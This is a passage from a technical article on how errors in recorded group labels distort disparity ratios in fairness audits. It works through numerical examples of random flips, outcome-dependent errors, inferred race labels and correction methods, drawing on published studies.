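| Symmetric random flips, rate unknown | 0 to 0.80 |
| Symmetric random flips, at most 12% | 0.48 to 0.80 |
| Symmetric random flips, 8% to 12% | 0.48 to 0.67 |
| Symmetric random flips, exactly 10% | 0.60 |

The first row allows the worst possible pattern of mistakes. If all 1,080 refused people with label 1 really belonged to group 0, and 420 accepted people with label 0 really belonged to group 1, everyone in group 1 would have been accepted. An auditor who knows only that most labels are right can't tell which group is worse off. Assuming that flips are random and symmetric rules out this pattern, so that assumption affects the result more than any later refinement of the flip rate.

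*Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data* (Molinari, 2008) gives a general method for this kind of calculation. A matrix of error probabilities links the true distribution to the recorded one, as in the matrix correction for known flips. The analyst lists what is known about the matrix, such as a maximum error rate, and finds every true distribution consistent with those constraints and the recorded data. The method can therefore handle equal error rates, unequal ones, or an upper limit on each.

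Xin and colleagues mention partial identification as a possible alternative to relying on inferred race in fairness audits. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, do this for files that lack group labels altogether. They consider a bank that knows its customers' savings and occupations, and a census that links occupation to ethnicity. The three yes-or-no variables give eight unknown probabilities, and the two sources supply six independent constraints. The researchers step through the possible values of the remaining two probabilities and calculate the disparity ratio for each combination.

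In 25,000 simulated audits, the resulting range always contained the true ratio, but its average width was 1.83, which can span both severe disadvantage and a large advantage. In an example with census income data, however, every possible ratio was below 0.8, so an auditor could draw that conclusion despite the missing information. Ramineni and colleagues also added assumptions to get a single number. One such model's estimate was off by 0.001 on the COMPAS data and by 0.162 on the income data, and an auditor without the true labels could not have known whether the error was small or large.

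A few true labels can narrow the range considerably. Elzayn, Black and colleagues, in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, combine a small sample of true labels with an estimated probability of group membership for everyone else. They calculate the difference in positive rates in two ways. In the running example, people with label 1 have a probability of 0.50 of belonging to group 1, and people with label 0 have a probability of 0.012:

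- Weighting every person by these probabilities gives positive rates of 0.410 and 0.488, a gap of 7.8 percentage points.
- Dividing the recorded gap of 9.8 points by the difference in probabilities, 0.488, gives 20 points.

The second answer is exact here because the flips are unrelated to the outcome. If they are related, both answers can be wrong, but the true gap lies between them if two remaining relationships have the same sign. The first is between outcome and estimated probability among people of the same true group, and the second is between outcome and true group among people with the same estimated probability. The auditor can check this condition with the small sample of true labels. In tests on voter records and COMPAS, these bounds were up to 5.5 times tighter than those from earlier methods. They apply to differences in rates, so an auditor who wants a ratio must also bound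 the comparison group's rate.

### A table of corrected ratios

When the auditor has only a rough idea of the flip rate, the simplest honest report is a table of corrected ratios. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, recommend a similar procedure for errors in outcomes and in the selection of people: vary the amount of error and watch how the fairness measure changes. They advise starting with few assumptions, because an unrealistic one can make a result look more secure than it is. For the employer's file, the table would be:

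| Assumed flip rate | Implied size of group 1 | Corrected ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,800 | 0.80 | 0.76 to 0.85 |
| 2% | 1,667 | 0.78 | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| 5% | 1,444 | 0.74 | 0.68 to 0.81 |
| 8% | 1,190 | 0.67 | 0.60 to 0.76 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.51 to 0.71 |
| 12% | 789 | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.64 |

The corrected ratio is below four-fifths at any flip rate above about 0.4%, and the whole interval is below it once the flip rate reaches about 6%. An auditor who cares only about the threshold can therefore check whether at least 6% of the labels are wrong, which is easier than determining whether the rate is 8% or 12%.

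The employer can use the second column to apply outside knowledge. If they are sure that at least 1,100 applicants belong to group 1, the flip rate can't be above about 9%, which rules out the last two rows.

The intervals in the table cover sampling error at one assumed flip rate and do not include uncertainty about the flip rate itself. Kunz and colleagues combine the two by taking every value that falls inside any of the intervals. If the evidence supports flip rates from 5% to 12%, the corrected ratios run from 0.48 to 0.74, and the combined interval runs from 0.36 to 0.81. A larger file would narrow the combined interval toward the range of corrected ratios, but no further. In the dental study, 11.8% of 3,378 six-year-olds had recorded decay, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. Allowing for an unknown error rate gave a range of 7.2% to 18.8%, and adding sampling error widened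 it only to 5.7% to 21.9%.

Including the uncorrected row lets readers see how much of the result comes from the correction. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) argues for printing such a baseline beside every published rate. In that study, hiding some group labels changed which model an audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons, but repeating the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed the recommendation more often, in 53.8%.

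## Label errors that do not push the ratio toward one

If label errors are symmetric random flips, the employer's recorded ratio of 0.80 is an upper limit on the true ratio. This assumes that mislabelled people have the same positive rate as the rest of their true group. When the errors are related to the outcome, the recorded ratio can exaggerate a disparity or reverse its direction, and correcting for random flips can make the estimate worse.

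### Errors that depend on the outcome

Suppose the employer's file lists 10% of the refused members of group 0 as group 1 and has the right label for everyone else. Recorded group 1 gains 450 people, all of them refused:

| Recorded label | Applicants | Accepted | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,450 | 300 | 0.207 |
| 0 | 8,550 | 4,500 | 0.526 |

The recorded ratio is 0.39, although the true ratio is 0.60. If 10% of the accepted members of group 0 were mislabelled instead, the recorded rates would be 750/1,450 = 0.517 for the disadvantaged group and 4,050/8,550 = 0.474 for group 0. The ratio would be 1.09, so the disadvantaged group would seem slightly favoured. In both cases, only 4.5% of the labels are wrong.

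Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, derived a formula that explains both results. They were studying race labels inferred from addresses, but the algebra holds for any label error. Call a group's correctly labelled members stayers, its mislabelled members leavers, and people from the other group who carry its label newcomers. Rearranged, the formula is:

measured rate − true rate = contamination share × (newcomers' rate − stayers' rate) − share of members lost × (leavers' rate − stayers' rate)

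Under random flips, leavers have the same rate as stayers, so the second term is zero. Newcomers have the other group's rate, so they pull the measured rate toward it. In the first example, the label errors widen the gap by changing both groups' measured rates. The newcomers to recorded group 1 have a rate of zero, so they change its measured rate by 0.31 × (0 − 0.30) = −0.093. Group 0 loses 5% of its members, all refused, which raises its measured rate by 0.05 × 0.526 = 0.026.

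An employer could cause a similar error by correcting the records of new hires but not those of rejected applicants. Suppose 10% of refused people in each group have the wrong label. The recorded ratio then depends on how many labels are wrong among accepted people:

| Wrong labels among accepted people | Recorded ratio |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.42 |
| 4.3% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 1.09 |

At 4.3%, two biases cancel and the recorded ratio happens to be right. Above about 16.6%, the direction of the disparity reverses.

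The usual correction makes the estimate in the first example worse. An auditor who learns that 4.5% of labels are wrong, and assumes the flips are random, would subtract 4.5% of all acceptances from each recorded group's acceptances and 4.5% of all applicants from its applicants. The resulting acceptance rates are 84/1,000 = 0.084 and 4,284/8,100 = 0.529. The corrected ratio is 0.16, much further from the true ratio than the original 0.39.

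### Decisions based on the recorded label

Flips can be perfectly random and still violate the model if the employer uses the flipped labels to make decisions. Suppose a tenth of the labels flip before the employer decides. The employer then accepts 30% of people with label 1 and 50% of people with label 0, whatever their true group. The recorded ratio is exactly 0.60, but a tenth of group 1 benefits from the wrong label and a tenth of group 0 suffers from it:

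true rate, group 1 = 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.32

true rate, group 0 = 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.48

The true ratio is 0.667, so the audit overstates the disparity between the true groups. Here the true rates are mixtures of the recorded rates, the reverse of the earlier sections.

Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information*, worked out both situations for systems that rank people. One of their measures compares how often members of each group outrank members of the other. If label errors are unrelated to the ranking scores within each true group, the true gap is larger than the recorded one. If the scores depend on the recorded label and have no other link to the true group, the true gap is smaller:

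true gap = recorded gap × (1 − sum of the two groups' error rates)

The same rule works for acceptance rates. For the employer, the true gap is 20 × 0.80 = 16 percentage points.

The usual correction enlarges the gap when it should shrink it. Suppose 540 of the 1,800 people with label 1 are accepted, and 4,100 of the 8,200 with label 0, so the measured ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. The correction gives acceptance rates of 76/800 = 0.095 and 3,636/7,200 = 0.505, which lowers the ratio to 0.19, when the true ratio is 0.667.

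The file can't be used to determine which correction is right, because either kind of employer could produce the same counts. Ghazimatin and colleagues prove a more general version of this in Theorem 3.1. They construct two ranking processes with identical recorded data, one perfectly fair and the other ranking every member of one group above every member of the other.

They tried both corrections on real data. The usual correction greatly reduced the error when they predicted authors' gender from first names and footballers' nationality from surnames. To test the reverse correction, they built models that used a predicted group label to produce the scores. This correction reduced the average error for two of their three fairness measures. Since they designed these models to fit the assumption, the tests do not show how often real decision systems fit it.

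### When recorded parity hides a disparity

Neither correction works when a system uses the recorded label together with other information related to the true group, as many systems do. Mozannar and colleagues warn that such a system can treat the recorded groups equally and still discriminate between the true groups. They are especially concerned about methods that adjust a finished model's decisions separately for each recorded group.

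In the original example with f = 0.10, the employer's recorded acceptance rates are 0.40 for label 1 and 0.498 for label 0. Suppose the employer notices the gap and accepts a random 16.3% of the refused people with label 1, which raises their recorded rate to 0.498. But 450 of the 1,080 refused people with label 1 belong to group 0, and the 70 refused members of group 1 with label 0 are not reconsidered. The true rates become 0.402 for group 1 and 0.508 for group 0, a ratio of 0.79. The recorded ratio is exactly one, and correcting for random flips leaves it at one.

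Mozannar and colleagues construct a starker case by letting decisions depend on whether the label is right. With the employer's group sizes and f = 0.05, it looks like this:

| True group | Recorded label | Applicants | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 950 | 700 |
| 0 | 1 | 450 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 8,550 | 4,300 |

In the first construction, each recorded group has an acceptance rate of 50%, but the true rates are 70% for group 1 and 48% for group 0. The case is artificial because an employer would need information about people's groups beyond the recorded labels to make decisions this way. The second construction treats the true groups equally and the recorded groups unequally.

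Mozannar and colleagues propose measuring the system before the adjustment. The employer's original decisions did not use the label, so the usual correction recovers the true rates of 0.30 and 0.50. A refused member of group 1 has a 90% chance of carrying label 1, and so has a 0.90 × 0.163 = 0.146 chance of being accepted later. The final rate for group 1 is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.146 = 0.402, which matches the direct count. Mozannar and colleagues use this calculation to choose adjustments that equalize error rates between the true groups. On the Adult census data, their two-step method produced less discrimination than the first step alone at every privacy level they tried, with some loss of accuracy.

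### Unequal flip rates

Now suppose errors are unrelated to the outcome, but members of group 1 carry the wrong label with probability f1 and members of group 0 with probability f0. The factor that shrinks the difference in rates becomes:

1 − α − β = (1 − f1 − f0)π(1 − π) / [recorded share × (1 − recorded share)]

Awasthi and colleagues derived an equivalent expression for gaps in true-positive rates. The factor is positive whenever f1 + f0 is below one, so the recorded ratio still lies between the true ratio and one. If the sum is above one, the labels are mostly backwards and the recorded ratio falls on the opposite side of one from the true ratio.

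When label error rates differ between groups, a correction that assumes they are equal can bias the ratio more than the errors did. Suppose 30% of group 1 carry label 0 and everyone in group 0 has the right label. The recorded rates are 210/700 = 0.30 and 4,590/9,300 = 0.494, so the recorded ratio is 0.61, close to the true ratio of 0.60. An auditor who knows only that 3% of all labels are wrong, and assumes the errors are symmetric, would calculate corrected rates of 66/400 = 0.165 and 4,446/9,000 = 0.494, giving a ratio of 0.33.

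One-sided errors are common in registers, such as the Finnish vaccination register, which tend to omit people more often than they wrongly include them. An auditor using such a register needs a separate error rate for each group.

The total number of errors is also a poor guide to the size of the bias, because errors in the larger group affect it far more. Similarly, Awasthi and colleagues concluded that when software predicts people's groups, the best predictor for measuring a disparity is sometimes the one whose errors fall most unevenly on the two groups.

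### Three or more groups

With more than two groups, random flips can create a disparity between two groups that fare equally well. Suppose groups A, B and C make up 1%, 59% and 40% of applicants, and each person has a 5% chance of moving to each of the other two labels:

| Group | True share | True positive rate | Recorded share | Recorded positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.50 | 5.85% | 0.432 |
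| B | 59% | 0.50 | 55.15% | 0.493 |
| C | 40% | 0.30 | 39.00% | 0.315 |

The true ratio between A and B is 1.00, but the recorded ratio is 0.432/0.493 = 0.88. People from group C make up about a third of recorded group A and less than 4% of recorded group B, so their low acceptance rate lowers A's recorded rate far more than B's.

The error can be large enough to change an audit's verdict. If group C's acceptance rate were 0.10, the recorded ratio between A and B would be 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. The error can also reverse which group appears better off. If group A's true rate were 0.55 and the other rates stayed as in the table, the true ratio of A to B would be 1.10, but the recorded ratio would be 0.89.

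This is consistent with Lemma 1 of Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, which shows that randomized response cannot increase the largest gap in positive rates between any two groups. Each recorded rate is a weighted average of the true rates, so it cannot be higher than the highest true rate or lower than the lowest. In the example, the largest true gap is 20 percentage points, between C and the other two groups, and the largest recorded gap is 17.7 points. The gap between A and B can still grow from zero to 6.1 points because the lemma limits only the largest gap.

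By the same argument, label errors move the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest toward one, here from 0.60 to 0.64, but can move other ratios either way. In an audit under New York City's rules, label errors alone would lower group A's published ratio from 1.00 to 0.88.

The correction for several groups still works here. Among 10,000 applicants, the expected counts for recorded group A are 585 people and 252.5 acceptances. Subtracting 5% of all applicants and 5% of all acceptances gives an acceptance rate of (252.5 − 210)/(585 − 500) = 0.50. But Lemma 1 and the correction both require errors that are unrelated to the outcome. The earlier example with mislabelled refused applicants does not meet this requirement, and its gap grew from 20 points to 32.

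### Labels inferred from names and addresses

As Chen and colleagues recount in a 2019 paper, American regulators used race labels inferred from surnames and addresses to support a $98 million fine against a large car-loan company. The case was controversial partly because the method seemed to overestimate disparities, which the paper tries to explain.

In one example, two neighbourhoods have 100 applicants each. The high-income neighbourhood has 70 people from group 0 and 30 from group 1, and the low-income neighbourhood has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and no one in the low-income one, so the true approval rates are 70% for group 0 and 30% for group 1. An auditor who labels everyone by their neighbourhood's majority would measure 100% for group 0 and 0% for group 1, because the mislabelled members of group 1 are exactly those who got loans and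 the mislabelled members of group 0 are exactly those who didn't.

In a second example, the lender favours group 1 within each neighbourhood:

| Neighbourhood | Approval rate, group 0 | Approval rate, group 1 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 70% | 80% | 73% |
| Low income | 20% | 30% | 27% |

The true rates are 55% for group 0 and 45% for group 1, for a ratio of 0.82. The inferred labels give rates of 73% and 27%, for a ratio of 0.37. Label errors can also produce a measured disparity when the true rates are equal. If the approval rates for groups 0 and 1 were 56% and 78% in the high-income neighbourhood and 36% and 38% in the low-income one, both groups would have a true rate of 50%, but the measured ratio would be about 0.60.

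Inferred labels can also hide a disparity. If the lender approved 70% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 in both neighbourhoods, the errors would act like random flips, and the measured ratio would be 0.88 instead of the true 0.71.

These examples contain two effects, which Chen and colleagues combine in Corollary 3.4. Inferred labels overstate the gap under two conditions. First, group 1 does at least as well as group 0, both in places assigned to group 0 and in places assigned to group 1. Second, both groups do at least as well in places with more of group 0 as they do elsewhere. At least one of these comparisons must show a difference rather than a tie. If all the comparisons are reversed, the labels understate the gap. If the two effects conflict, their sizes determine whether the labels overstate or understate it.

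Auditors often assign a person to a group only if the estimated probability of membership exceeds a threshold, such as 80%, and leave everyone else out. Chen and colleagues tested this on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 with self-reported race. They inferred each applicant's race from the racial make-up of their census tract, without using surnames. The thresholded labels made approval rates look too low for black and Hispanic applicants but about right for white applicants, which exaggerated both groups' disparities with white applicants.

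The exaggeration arose because Black and Hispanic applicants who lived in tracts dominated by their own group had lower approval rates than those who lived elsewhere. Within tracts, white applicants tended to be approved more often than their neighbours, which partly offset the exaggeration. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the unlabelled share from 6.5% to 63% and made the exaggeration worse. Chen and colleagues caution against concluding that a low threshold is safer, because the smaller error came from two biases that happened to offset each other.

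The study also tested weighting everyone by their group probabilities, as LinkedIn's system does. The only source of bias in this method is the difference in outcomes between groups among people with the same probabilities. It understated the disparities for black and Hispanic applicants, because most people lived in tracts where white applicants did better than their black or Hispanic neighbours. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, thresholding could err in either direction, while weighting understated the gap only slightly. Two methods applied to the same file could therefore produce opposite errors.

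### Better predictions and better estimators

More accurate predictions of group membership do not necessarily give a more accurate estimate of disparity. Awasthi and colleagues trained seven models to predict gender on the Adult data, with accuracies between 82.7% and 84.5%. They used each model's predictions to measure an income classifier's gap in true-positive rates. The true gap was 11.5 percentage points, but the estimates ranged from 10.3 to 20.5 points, and six of the seven were too large. Unless those six overestimates were due to chance, the models' errors must have been related to the classifier's decisions, because unrelated errors could only have shrunk the gap.

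The surname-and-address method has similar weaknesses. *STRATA* (2025) reports that the method assigns the wrong group to 15.1% of people in Florida voter data and almost never identifies people in the "Other" category. It also cites a 2024 study by Greenwald and colleagues in which such errors changed measured approval gaps in small-business lending by up to 43%. The errors arise partly because the method assumes that surname and location are unrelated within each racial group, which Osoba and colleagues consider unlikely.

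Some researchers have therefore changed how they estimate the disparity. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) replaces the weighted average with a method designed to approach the true disparity as the data grow. Xin and colleagues describe another method, BIRDiE, which uses surnames to correct the bias. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. That assumption fails if a loan officer reacts to the surname itself.

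*ℓBISG* (2026) derives the bias that results from assigning everyone to their most probable group. As the sample grows, the estimate approaches the positive rate among people assigned to a group, which can differ from the rate among its actual members. As with random flips, a larger sample therefore does not remove the bias.

### Careless, strategic and missing answers

Careless form-filling seems close to the random-flip model, but careless applicants may also be less likely to be accepted. Suppose the true ratio is 0.60 and a tenth of each group tick a box at random, so that 5% of labels are wrong. If the mislabelled people have their group's usual acceptance rate, the recorded ratio is 0.73. It falls below the true ratio, to 0.57, if they have half that rate, and to 0.41 if the employer refuses all of them.

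Applicants may also choose a label they think will help them. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 members of group 1 claim to belong to group 0, and the employer accepts 100 of them and 200 of the other 800. Group 1's true acceptance rate is still 0.30 and group 0's is 0.50, so the true ratio is 0.60. The recorded rates are 200/800 = 0.25 for group 1 and 4,600/9,200 = 0.50 for group 0, so the recorded ratio is 0.50, which is further from one.

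False claims in the other direction can hide a disparity. If 2% of group 0 claimed to belong to group 1, hoping for preferential treatment, and 126 of these 180 people succeeded, the recorded ratio would be 0.73. A small number of successful false claims can change the ratio substantially when the claimed group is small.

Strategic misreporting is hard to measure because people who do it have a reason to hide it. In the citizenship survey discussed earlier, inconsistent answers suggested that some noncitizens had falsely claimed citizenship, but those answers do not measure how often noncitizens overall make such claims or how often job applicants misstate their group.

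Some people leave the question blank instead. Mozannar and colleagues show in Proposition 2 that an auditor can use data from just the people who answered if, within each true group, answering is unrelated to the outcome. If a random half of group 1 leaves the question blank, its measured rate stays at 0.30. But if half of its refused members leave it blank and everyone else answers, its measured rate rises to 300/650 = 0.46 and the ratio rises to 0.92.

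### Checks an auditor can run

The most useful check is to establish the true group of a random sample of people and compare acceptance rates within each combination of true group and recorded label. For the employer, the two main models predict different patterns:

| True group | Recorded label | Rate if errors are unrelated to the outcome | Rate if decisions use only the label |
|---|---|---|---|
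| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An auditor can distinguish the two models only by looking at people with wrong labels. If f = 0.10, a check of 900 random applicants would find about 81 mislabelled members of group 0. Around 40 of them would be accepted under the first model and 24 under the second, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. The check would find only about nine mislabelled members of group 1, too few to be informative, so the auditor may need to check more people from that group.

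The same sample can show whether error rates differ by outcome. In the example where only refused members of group 0 get the wrong label, 900 checks would find about 40 errors among 405 refused members of group 0 and none among 405 accepted members. The auditor can then correct each outcome separately:

true members of group 1 = (people with label 1 − f0 × everyone with that outcome) / (1 − f0 − f1)

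Here f0 and f1 are the error rates for that outcome. The corrected number of refused applicants in group 1 is (1,150 − 0.10 × 5,200)/0.90 = 700. The 300 acceptances need no correction, so group 1's acceptance rate is 300/1,000 = 0.30, which matches the true rate. With three or more groups, the auditor also needs to record which wrong label each mislabeled person received, because one overall error rate doesn't show which groups the people mislabeled into each group came from.

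Ghazimatin and colleagues tested their assumptions statistically on data that included the true groups, but they note that auditors may not have such data. They rejected an assumption only if the tests failed in both groups, which is a lenient rule. In a small sample, passing such a test is weak evidence that the errors are harmless.

Even without verified labels, the auditor can check whether the decision system had access to the group label, whether anyone added or corrected labels after the decisions, and whether accepted and refused people left the question blank at different rates. In the example with a ratio of 0.92, 6.7% of refused applicants have no label, while every accepted applicant has one. For inferred labels, the auditor can recalculate the ratio with several thresholds and with probability weights. If the results differ widely, only a sample with known groups can show which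 is closest to the truth.
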